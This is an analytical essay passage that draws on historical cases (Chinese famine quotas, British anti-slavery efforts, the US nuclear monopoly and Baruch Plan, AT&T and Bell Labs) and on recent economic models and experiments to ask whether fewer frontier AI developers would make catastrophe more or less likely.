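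Their explanation is that the government set each region's quota in advance from past harvests, and took a larger share from more productive regions. It could not easily adjust the quotas when the harvest failed. Suppose two equally populous regions expect to produce 300 and 150 units of grain per person, and people need 80 to survive. The government plans to leave everyone 130, so it sets quotas of 170 and 20. Both harvests then come in 20 per cent below expectations.

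| | Productive region | Poorer region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest per person | 300 | 150 |
| Quota | 170 | 20 |
| Actual harvest | 240 | 120 |
| Grain left | 70 | 100 |

The regions keep 85 per person on average, which is enough, but people in the productive region starve.

Meng and colleagues distrusted the official harvest figures, so they estimated production from weather, soil and other data that officials had less reason or opportunity to falsify. They measured the famine's severity in each county by how many people born around the famine years were still alive in 1990. They calculate that the quota system explains 32 to 43 per cent of the deaths, and cite another study that attributes about 16 per cent to the political radicalism of local leaders. The government blamed bad weather and local officials who had exaggerated their harvests.

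False reports were therefore only part of the problem. With fixed quotas, even honest forecasts could have led to famine if the harvest fell short of them. Meng and colleagues attribute the rigid quotas partly to poor communications and a weak state, and a modern government with better data could adjust much faster. But Peng's warning reached Mao several months before deaths peaked in the spring of 1960, and better data would not have taken away Mao's power to ignore it.

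### Britain and the slave trade

Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried 52 per cent of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic, and in 1805–1806 British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar. Parliament nevertheless banned the slave trade in 1807, and in 1833 it passed a law to free the empire's slaves. Britain also spent sixty years trying to make other countries end the trade. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) estimates that this effort killed about 5,000 Britons, mostly through disease, and cost Britain 1.78 per cent of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867.

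| Source of loss | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Navy, diplomacy and courts | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Lost slave trade, including supplies | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Lost trade in carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Higher sugar prices | 0.24% |

The campaign's direct cost was therefore less than a thirtieth of the total. Most of the rest is business that Kaufmann and Pape think Britain would otherwise have had, which is much harder to establish than naval spending. The figure for compensation is more certain. Britain paid £20 million, or about 5 per cent of a year's GDP according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), to the owners and not to the people they had enslaved. Even if the total is too high, the sacrifice was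 unusual. By comparison, rich countries' untied development aid averaged 0.23 per cent of their income between 1975 and 1996.

Historians disagree about how much Britain's campaign against the slave trade achieved. The navy captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but slavers still carried an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic per decade from 1811 to 1850. Marginal Revolution reports research by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, who found that the patrols were at best modestly effective, although they occupied over 14 per cent of the fleet at their peak. The main change came in 1850, when Brazil began to enforce a ban on slave imports. Kaufmann and Pape credit Britain with this because its navy had just attacked slave ships in Brazilian waters, and on that basis they attribute about 80 per cent of the trade's elimination to British efforts. *Myths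 and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012) puts more weight on Brazil's role. Brazil had outlawed the trade in 1831 but had been unable or unwilling to enforce the law.

Kaufmann and Pape trace Britain's campaign against the slave trade to Protestant Dissenters who wanted to rid their own society of corruption. Britain's two main parties were so evenly matched that both needed these voters. Gwee and Tan also found that members of Parliament voted to keep the patrols mainly out of moral conviction. Few scholars still defend the older view that Britain acted from economic interest because its sugar colonies were already in decline. Britain's naval power made the campaign possible, but the motive came from voters and from competition between parties.

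Other institutions limited how Britain pursued its campaign against the slave trade. In 1817 a British judge, Sir William Scott, ruled that the navy had no right to search foreign ships in peacetime, so the government had to negotiate treaties country by country. This slowed the campaign and probably cost lives, but it also protected other countries from a navy that could have used the slave trade as a pretext to control their shipping. France and the United States suspected Britain of using it this way.

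Dominance had also helped Britain build up the slave trade, and Britain's later record was mixed even inside the empire. In *Capital and Coercion*, Martins (2026) uses tax records from the Cape Colony to show that households kept accumulating slaves for decades after 1807. Slaves had become more valuable as financial assets once imports stopped. In West Africa, the campaign against the trade led Britain to overthrow a ruler of Lagos in 1851 and annex the city ten years later.

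### Why the United States did not attack in the 1940s

Dominant states may also try to destroy their rivals while they can. When Rome attacked Carthage in 149 BC, Carthage had already lost two major wars and all its colonies, and had paid Rome tribute for decades. The Romans killed or enslaved the whole population. Fettweis concludes from this war that without a common enemy, Romans turned on each other and destroyed their republic. He also argues that the stronger a country is, the more danger it sees, because a state at the top can only move down, so its leaders treat disorder anywhere as a threat. If he is right, a secure hegemon would not necessarily be calm. Searle (2025), a historian who reviewed the book, finds its conclusions somewhat disjointed. Searle also thinks that another of its main ideas, that strategy is hardest when no serious threat exists, was more convincing when Fettweis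 finished the manuscript in early 2022 than three years later.

The United States was in a similar position between August 1945 and August 1949, when it alone had atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, wrote that a truly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. The American government did neither. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, President Truman sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but supplied the city by air instead of fighting his way in. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, calls American self-restraint in these years striking.

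Part of the explanation is that the American monopoly was weak. The United States had about 9 bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. It had also sent most of its soldiers home, while the Soviet army could probably have overrun Western Europe. In 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The monopoly was therefore not a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. American leaders also thought they had more time than they did. In the summer of 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency considered 1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one that August.

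Moral objections also mattered. A 1950 review of American strategy rejected a surprise attack partly because many Americans would find it repugnant, and Truman said publicly that the country did not believe in preventive war. The early 1950s are a better test of this restraint, because by 1953 the United States had roughly ten times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and its arsenal included the first hydrogen bomb designs. Eisenhower's government discussed preventive war and formally rejected it in 1954. By then, though, a failed attack could have led to nuclear retaliation, at least against America's allies.

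### The attempt to give up the monopoly

American officials also considered placing atomic energy under international control. In March 1946 a group of advisers that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer completed the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The group mainly argued that inspections and policing would not be enough, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also help to make bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what its owners intended (Signore Galilei, *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes*, 2026). They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or control all the world's uranium and thorium, from the mine onwards. Any national uranium mine or fuel plant would then break the rules, whatever its purpose, and inspectors would only have to find it.

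The authority would also spread its own plants among many countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, other countries would know immediately and have plants of their own. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the scheme relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, so it depended on the Soviet Union's willingness to take part.

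Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added penalties for countries that broke the rules and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the penalties. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN Atomic Energy Commission, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005).

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Every country would first destroy its atomic weapons and promise not to make more, and the controls would come afterwards. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's plan required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building them.

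To illustrate how much trust this required, suppose a Soviet leader valued effective international control at 10, an arms race at 0 and a permanent American monopoly at −30. If *p* is the chance that the United States would keep its promise, accepting the plan is worth 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*), which is better than an arms race only if *p* is above 75 per cent. An American leader who feared a secret Soviet bomb could have made the same calculation about Gromyko's proposal. Both sides could therefore prefer international control to an arms race and still refuse to move first.

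The commission approved a version of the American plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. Talks continued without result until the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and the United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952.

Historians disagree about who was responsible for the Baruch Plan's failure. Some blame Baruch's demand for automatic punishment, which Stalin was almost certain to reject because the United States and its allies had a majority in the United Nations. Stalin also had other reasons to distrust the United States. It tested a bomb at Bikini Atoll just over two weeks after Baruch's speech, and in August Congress forbade sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, which had helped to build the first bombs. Others doubt that any American offer would have worked. Stalin had ordered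 an all-out bomb programme within weeks of Hiroshima, and his spies had already obtained the design of the plutonium bomb.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that radical proposals for control can win broad support when a technology threatens human survival, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". A government may endorse a plan that it expects its rival to reject. BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* lists two conditions that made such proposals politically possible: the technology was spectacularly disruptive, and world politics was already in crisis. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had also shown everyone the danger, and there may be no such demonstration of a new technology's danger before governments have to agree on rules.

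After 1949 the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build hydrogen bombs, and by the mid-1980s the world had roughly 70,000 nuclear warheads. A more limited approach worked better than the original plan for an international authority. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, had far weaker powers than the proposed authority, but its inspections, together with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and American security guarantees, have helped limit the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. Signore Galilei concludes that a monopoly over a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial measures aimed at particular risks.

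It is hard to say whether the United States used its nuclear monopoly well. It considered a better option, international control, but nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have accepted any version of it. Starting a war that would have killed millions looks like a terrible alternative, partly because no nuclear war has happened since. If the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had ended in nuclear war, historians might have asked why the United States had let its monopoly lapse.

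Ferguson draws a parallel with America's current lead in AI. He argues that China may strike first against that lead, for example by taking control of Taiwan's chip industry, unless its leader has great faith in American restraint. A hegemon's good intentions may not prevent conflict if its rivals cannot rely on them.

### Institutions that limited their founder

In 1945 the United States made about half of the world's manufactured goods. It led the creation of the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and a system of trade rules. Between 1948 and 1952 it also gave Western Europe about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan, mostly as grants. It could instead have withdrawn from world affairs, as it largely did after the First World War, when it stayed out of the League of Nations and insisted that its allies repay their debts.

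The institutions gave weaker countries a voice and placed some limits on American policy. The political scientist G. John Ikenberry argues that this was also good strategy, because weaker states join an order more willingly if its leader accepts rules too. The United States kept important privileges, including a veto in the Security Council and enough votes in the International Monetary Fund to block major decisions. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Safeguarding Democratic Capitalism*, the historian Melvyn Leffler argues that the United States has acted out of self-interest, seeking an international environment in which democratic capitalism could flourish at home.

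Western Europe and Japan recovered quickly after the Second World War and remained democratic. Economic historians disagree about how much the Marshall Plan contributed to this recovery. Much of Europe was already recovering in 1947, and some historians think the market reforms attached to the aid mattered more than the money. The United States treated some other countries very differently, helping to overthrow elected governments in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954.

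The United States had a rival, which weakens this case as evidence for a benevolent hegemon. Truman's government won support for the Marshall Plan in Congress largely by arguing that poverty would help communist parties take power. Without the Soviet Union, American voters might have preferred to keep the money. The limits on the United States also lasted only as long as it accepted them. In 1971 President Nixon stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold, which ended a central part of the monetary system his predecessors had built. Since 2019 the World Trade Organization's appeals court has been unable to hear cases because the United States has blocked the appointment of new judges.

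### AT&T and Bell Labs

The American telephone company AT&T dominated its industry for much of the twentieth century. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, report that in 1956 it controlled 98 per cent of the country's long-distance facilities and 85 per cent of its local ones. Its subsidiary Western Electric made more than 90 per cent of telephone equipment. The group was known as the Bell System.

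The Bell System used part of its income to run Bell Labs, perhaps the most inventive industrial laboratory in history. In 1950 Bell Labs employed 6,000 people, a third of them scientists and engineers. It produced the transistor, the first practical solar cell and information theory, and contributed to cellular telephones and the laser. Olson's concept of encompassing interest, applied to a firm, explains why the monopoly had good reasons to pay for basic research. Its income was secure, and it operated so many parts of the telephone network that an unexpected discovery was likely to be useful somewhere.

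The same position gave AT&T reasons to obstruct inventions that threatened it. In the 1960s the engineer Paul Baran proposed packet switching, which breaks messages into small pieces that travel separately and is now the basis of the internet. By Baran's later account, AT&T's managers said it would not work and that they would not help create a competitor. Others built the first packet-switching networks without AT&T's leadership.

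The government challenged AT&T slowly and with divided aims. In 1949 it sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T, accusing the group of shutting out competitors, partly by refusing to license its patents. The Department of Defense, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied to keep the group together. The 1956 settlement left the Bell System intact but required it to license 7,820 existing patents free of charge and to stay out of other industries.

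Watzinger and colleagues used this settlement to test whether the patents had been holding back other inventors. They compared each Bell patent with others from the same year and technical field that other inventors had cited equally often before 1949. The two groups received similar numbers of citations until 1954. Over the next five years, other companies' citations of the Bell patents rose 17 per cent relative to the comparison group. Young and small companies and individual inventors accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase. The total number of patents also grew 25 per cent more in the affected fields than in similar ones.

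None of the extra citations came from telecommunications equipment, the industry the lawsuit targeted. Competitors there could now use Bell's inventions, but the Bell telephone companies still refused to connect telephones that Western Electric had not made. The innovation came from fields where Bell held patents but did not control the customers, such as electronics and computers. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, credited the lawsuit with helping to start the American semiconductor industry.

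AT&T kept its local telephone companies until 1984, when another lawsuit forced it to give them up. As ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech, We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023) points out, breakups can be very expensive, and there is little evidence on whether they are worth it. After AT&T's breakup, American patenting in telecommunications rose by 19 per cent. Bell's successor companies took out fewer patents but produced as many top inventions as before.

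Patents and citations are imperfect measures of progress, and these studies cannot show whether several competing firms would have paid for the research that led to the transistor. They suggest that the results of research concentrated in one firm can still be widely used if someone outside the firm can force it to share them. An AI developer that used its best systems only internally would be harder to force to share, because it would have no customers to whom a court could guarantee access.

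### When nobody was in charge

Systems of independent powers have failed badly too. After a Serbian nationalist killed the heir to the Austrian throne in June 1914, Austria decided to punish Serbia, Russia supported Serbia, Germany supported Austria, and within weeks most of Europe was at war. Britain's foreign secretary, Edward Grey, had proposed a conference of the four powers not directly involved, and the German emperor had suggested that Austria stop after occupying Belgrade. Either would have been better than war, but no one had the authority to make the others wait. Fettweis puts the deaths at eleven million and adds that none of the governments could explain what victory was supposed to achieve, even after the first offensives had failed.

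A hegemon could probably have prevented the First World War, but an attempt to become one may have helped cause it. The German historian Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany's leaders accepted or even wanted war in order to dominate Europe. More recent historians, such as Christopher Clark, spread the blame among all the powers. If Fischer was right, the prospect of hegemony can be dangerous even if hegemony itself brings peace.

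Climate policy has failed more slowly. In 1992 nearly every government agreed to prevent dangerous interference with the climate. Economists had already proposed taxes on carbon emissions, yet yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60 per cent above their 1990 level. Each country bears the full cost of its own cuts but receives only a fraction of the benefit. A world government would not have this problem, though its rulers might care more about cheap energy than about the climate.

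The United States, the nearest thing to a hegemon, did not solve climate change. In the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed, it was more dominant than at any time since the 1940s. But in 1997 its Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that spared developing countries from new limits, and the country never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, agreed later that year.

Independent countries cooperated to protect the ozone layer through the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which has phased out about 99 per cent of ozone-depleting chemicals. Cooperation was easier because only a few companies made most of these chemicals and substitutes were becoming available. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them an economic reason to join.

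Competition has helped with the climate as well. After Bell Labs built the first practical solar cell in 1954, Japan, Germany and other countries subsidised the technology at different times, and Chinese manufacturers then produced it in huge quantities. The price of solar panels fell by about 90 per cent in the 2010s. No single government planned this, and none could have stopped it by ending its support.

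## Does having fewer AI developers make catastrophe less likely?

The main safety argument for having only a few developers of frontier AI, or just one, is that each new competitor may give the others another reason to hurry. A developer that hurries keeps most of the gains from speed but bears only part of the danger, because an AI system that escapes its control may harm people everywhere. The main argument against having so few is that rivals can expose each other's mistakes and compete to offer safer products, while a lone developer has nobody to correct it. Formal models of AI races mostly represent the first argument and leave out the second.

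### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) began formal work on AI races by modelling several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

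Suppose two such teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, and both know this. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 0.2. The follower would then cut its safety to just under 0.2 to win, because a small chance of success is better than the nothing it gets from losing. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its safety to 0.3. The follower would then have to give up all precautions to compete, and would gain nothing by winning. So the leader wins, with a 70 per cent risk of disaster. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5, this leader could choose a safety level of 0.6 and still win.

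When *μ* is 1, the average gap between the best two of *n* teams is 1/(*n* + 1). At full enmity, the average risk is therefore two-thirds with two teams and three-quarters with three. Extra teams increase the risk here because they make it more likely that another team is close behind the leader.

In one version of the model, an extra team can make the race safer. The table gives the risk of disaster according to Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

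| Teams | Capabilities public, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | Capabilities public, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 4 | Capabilities private, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 12% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 75% | 17% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 80% | 22% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 83% | 27% | 4.0% |

When *μ* is 4, capability matters much more than cutting precautions, because giving up all precautions adds only 1 to a team's score while capabilities can differ by 4. In the last column, where each team knows only its own capability, strong teams take full precautions and only weak ones cut them. Adding a third team lowers the risk because a weak team is less likely to win. As more teams join, even fairly strong ones begin to cut precautions, and with six teams the risk is 6.4 per cent, higher than with two.

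A lone team in this model gains nothing by cutting safety, so it takes total precautions and causes no disasters. But that result depends on the assumption that total safety is always achievable and that its only drawback is falling behind competitors. A real monopolist might not know how to make its AI safe, or might cut safety because it is impatient for the income.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which raises the chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe. If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in a UChicago Harris article (2026)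 that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

This model doesn't imply that fewer developers are always safer either. Adding a government project that put safety before speed might lower the risk, because it could lead private firms to be more careful. The effect of resources also depends on the number of firms. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but when there are few firms it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. Limiting computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a small industry.

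### How much faster do racing developers go?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up the most dangerous stage of AI development. This stage, the takeoff period, begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that each lab divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. Part of the danger comes from using a powerful model and grows each month, while the rest comes from training stronger models with unknown properties and grows with each gain in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both. One year of ordinary safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what it would have been.

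A lab that slows down reaches each level with more knowledge but also spends more months there. In Gan's baseline, the extra knowledge has a much larger effect than the extra time.

| Arrangement | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 18 | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three labs, common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 30 | 47% |
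| Three labs, no prize for speed | 55 | 12% |
| Three labs, common rule | 69 | 6% |

Under the common rule in the last row, every lab uses the same share of its computing power for capability research, set at the level that is best for the labs as a group. The risk under this rule is, more precisely, 5.8 per cent. If every lab devoted a quarter of its computing power to safety instead of a twentieth, the risk would be 4.1 per cent under the common rule and 53.6 per cent in a race.

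To explain why racing labs go so fast, Gan asks how much hazard a month's delay must remove before a lab will accept it. Hazard here is the risk of catastrophe per month, and it adds up over time just as a regime's risk of losing power does. For *N* racing labs the required reduction is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

The discount rate *r* measures impatience and is 0.25 per cent a month. *π* is the share of the industry's value that the winner receives as a prize, and Gan sets it at one half. *κ* measures how much an early arrival improves the chance of winning. Gan sets it at 0.075, which gives a lab with a one-year head start two and a half times a rival's odds.

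With three labs, the formula gives about 8.3 per cent. Impatience accounts for 0.25 points of this. Another 0.5 points come from the hazard externality, the catastrophe risk that one developer's speed imposes on others. Each lab counts only a third of the danger it causes, so a delay has to remove three times as much risk to seem worthwhile. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize. Under a common rule, no lab gains a head start and the labs count the danger to the whole industry, so they accept any delay that removes at least 0.25 per cent.

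The contest between labs seems to add more risk than their failure to count all the danger they create, but its share depends on which cause is removed first. If speed no longer affected who won the prize, the risk would fall from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the improvement from a common rule. If each lab first had to count all the danger it created, the risk would fall to 33 per cent, and removing the contest would then supply only 39 per cent of the improvement. The average of the two orders is 65 per cent. The causes multiply each other because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger also responds three times as strongly to the prize.

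In a second version, Gan lowers the probability of catastrophe in a race to 25 per cent. A common rule then reduces it to 3.8 per cent. The contest explains 69 per cent of the difference if removed first, 20 per cent if removed second, and 44 per cent on average. This matters for policy because sharing the winner's prize would do the most good if the contest is the main problem, while making developers pay for the danger they create would do the most good if the hazard externality is.

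### How much depends on assumed numbers?

Gan takes the 18 months, the 75 per cent and the number of companies from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. He assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research and chooses *κ* to match. The model's probabilities therefore aren't forecasts, and we can't use them to judge how dangerous a race is, only how the danger would change under other arrangements if the assumptions were right.

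The most important assumption is that safety knowledge accumulates with time. If it didn't, slowing down would only expose a lab to danger for longer, and there would be no reason to delay, either for racing labs or under a common rule. The length of the takeoff period also matters. If it lasted nine months, a lab whose rivals raced at Gan's assumed speed would do best either to stop almost completely or to go as fast as possible, and the formula would no longer describe what labs do.

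Some of the results are also hard to imagine in practice. When four or five labs race, they leave no computing power for customers, and they lose nothing by this because the model doesn't include customer revenue. Under the common rule, labs spend only 0.06 per cent of their computing power on capability research. They can finish within six years only because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, growing nearly 3,000-fold in 69 months. The rule that allows at most a year's delay is a more plausible policy, but it reduces the risk much less.

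The effect of adding a competitor depends on how its danger is counted. In the main version of Gan's model, total danger at a given speed is the same however many labs there are, so extra labs affect risk only by changing incentives. In another version, each lab adds its own danger. Labs may then race less hard as their number grows beyond three, but total risk still rises in every case he calculates, from one lab to five.

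Publishing research could have the same effect as a common rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance everyone's AI, so each would take into account all the danger it added. Gan finds that labs would then slow to the pace set by the common rule. He warns that real open-source releases come late, that labs would keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would read the findings. The model also covers only catastrophes caused by losing control of AI, so it leaves out terrorists who might use published findings to build weapons.

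### Can rivals slow down without a rule?

Arms races sometimes stop because each side can see that the other has stopped. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and see each other's progress. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. While the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits could happen at any time. Racing at top speed makes a firm's own profits grow at a rate *α* and reduces its rival's at a rate *β*.

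Whether the firms race depends on how the disaster rate compares with two thresholds, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. If *α* is 20 per cent a year, *β* is 10 per cent, *g* is one half, and the disaster rate is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, the thresholds are 5 and 10 per cent a year.

- **Below 5 per cent**, the firms race. Racing together makes their profits grow by 10 per cent a year instead of 5, and they consider this worth the risk.
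- **Between 5 and 10 per cent**, they may either race or keep pace with safety research. Both would prefer to keep pace, but a firm that slows down gains nothing if its rival goes on racing.
- **Above 10 per cent**, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would do better to slow down for a while even if its rival didn't.

In the middle range, each firm's choice depends on what it expects from the other, so an early period of restraint or recklessness could determine what follows. Faster safety research lowers both thresholds, which would be 2 and 4 per cent if safety research advanced at 80 per cent of the firms' top speed.

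In the lowest range of disaster rates, both firms would prefer racing to pacing, so they would have no reason to agree to slow down. This holds even at a rate of 4 per cent a year, where the chance of disaster within a decade would be about one in three. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms cared about losses to society.

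*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches the bleaker conclusion that a greater danger does not deter anyone. Suppose that whoever deploys AGI first has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in which each side loses 1,000, and otherwise wins a prize of 50. Going first has an expected value of 35 − 300, and letting the rival go first has an expected value of 0 − 300. The difference is 35, and would be the same if each side lost a million. This reasoning holds if the rival will certainly deploy soon and is just as likely to cause a catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms can respond to each other, so one firm's restraint may lead to the other's, and a greater danger makes restraint more attractive.

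Tan proposes holding developers liable for catastrophic damage or making the winner share its prize. Liability may deter a developer beforehand, but no court could collect damages after an existential catastrophe.

An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), directly compares two firms with a monopolist. In its model, a firm that stops developing AI can't start again, and the danger comes only from developing more advanced AI. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, two firms develop AI at least as far as a monopolist would, but there is a limit to how far they go. They can stop at the same point as a monopolist if every advance raises a firm's profits by the same percentage whatever its rival has built, because having a rival then gives the firm no extra reason to continue.

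Competition looks much worse by comparison if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, or if each firm has little confidence that its rival is rational. In either case, racing until disaster strikes can be an equilibrium. Faster detection usually helps, but at moderate levels of trust it can make matters worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

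These results are compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge of rivals is dangerous, because the teams in their model choose a safety level only once. Knowing that a rival is close gives a team a reason to cut safety, and the team can't reward the rival's restraint later. When firms interact repeatedly, they need to observe each other in order to reward restraint and respond to cheating. AI companies keep some of their strongest systems private, and Fudenberg and Koh show that the longer such systems stay hidden, the harder it is to sustain pacing, since a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rivals react.

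### What people do in a laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company. In every round, both players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

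Both of the researchers' main preregistered predictions failed. People in the 90 per cent group did not choose unsafe development significantly less often than those in the 60 per cent group, and participants' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs.

The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. When a player was level with the opponent and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8 (a coefficient of 0.607, *p* = 0.002). A player who would otherwise have chosen unsafe development half the time would then choose it about 65 per cent of the time.

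The evidence that falling behind made people less careful is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just played safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third (a coefficient of −0.296 for each step ahead, *p* = 0.048). Without an adjustment for players' first moves, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant. The effect also depended on the player's own last move. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to make another.

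Since the researchers found these patterns only after their predictions had failed, another experiment would have to confirm them. Each player also risked only their own winnings, so nobody had to decide whether to endanger others. And because the game always had two players, it could test how people respond to one rival, but not whether more rivals make them less careful.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports results from AI models playing the same game, including versions with three to five players. Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of players, and the pattern differed between models. This is poor evidence about companies, because when one small model was tested on its understanding of the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. The paper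 also reports that human winners chose unsafe development 16 percentage points more often than losers. If real races work the same way, the first developer to reach AGI will tend to be one of the less careful ones.

### The case for several developers

The models of Armstrong, Gan and others don't include customers who might pay for safety. In other industries, producers compete for such customers. When Euro NCAP began publishing crash tests of cars in 1997, manufacturers complained that its standards were too strict for any car to earn four stars. Volvo earned them within months, and safety ratings soon became part of car advertising. AI companies that compete for customers have similar reasons to offer systems that don't leak data, invent facts or delete files, while a monopolist has less to fear from dissatisfied customers.

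This kind of competition works best for harms that customers notice and suffer themselves. A driver who buys a safer car is less likely to die in it. But a bank that buys an AI model less likely to cause a global catastrophe receives only a tiny part of the benefit, so it has little reason to pay more. Some research is useful both to customers and for preventing catastrophe, since methods that make a model reliably follow a customer's instructions may also help keep more powerful models under control. Competition is unlikely to lead developers to fund safety research that has no commercial use.

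Rivals also have the skill and motive to find each other's mistakes. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested some of each other's models and published the faults they found. A monopolist could hire outside testers, but they would depend on it for access and perhaps income, and few people outside it would have experience with equally advanced systems. A researcher who disagreed with a lone developer about safety could not leave for a more careful competitor.

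A simple calculation illustrates the value of this scrutiny. Suppose each developer's AI has a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophic flaw, and the developer's own tests catch half of such flaws. With one developer, the risk of an undetected flaw is 10 per cent. With three developers whose flaws are independent, the risk that at least one AI has an undetected flaw is 27 per cent. But if each developer's two rivals also test its AI, and each catches half of the remaining flaws, the risk per developer falls to 2.5 per cent and the total to about 7 per cent. In this example, having several developers is safer only if rivals' tests catch flaws that a developer's own tests miss.

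Scrutiny also has to come early enough, and someone has to act on it. OpenAI and Anthropic tested models that were already public. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that measuring a system's risk loses much of its value if the developer can't hold the system back when the result is bad. Racing makes holding back harder and leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability, so it may cancel much of the benefit of having rivals as critics.

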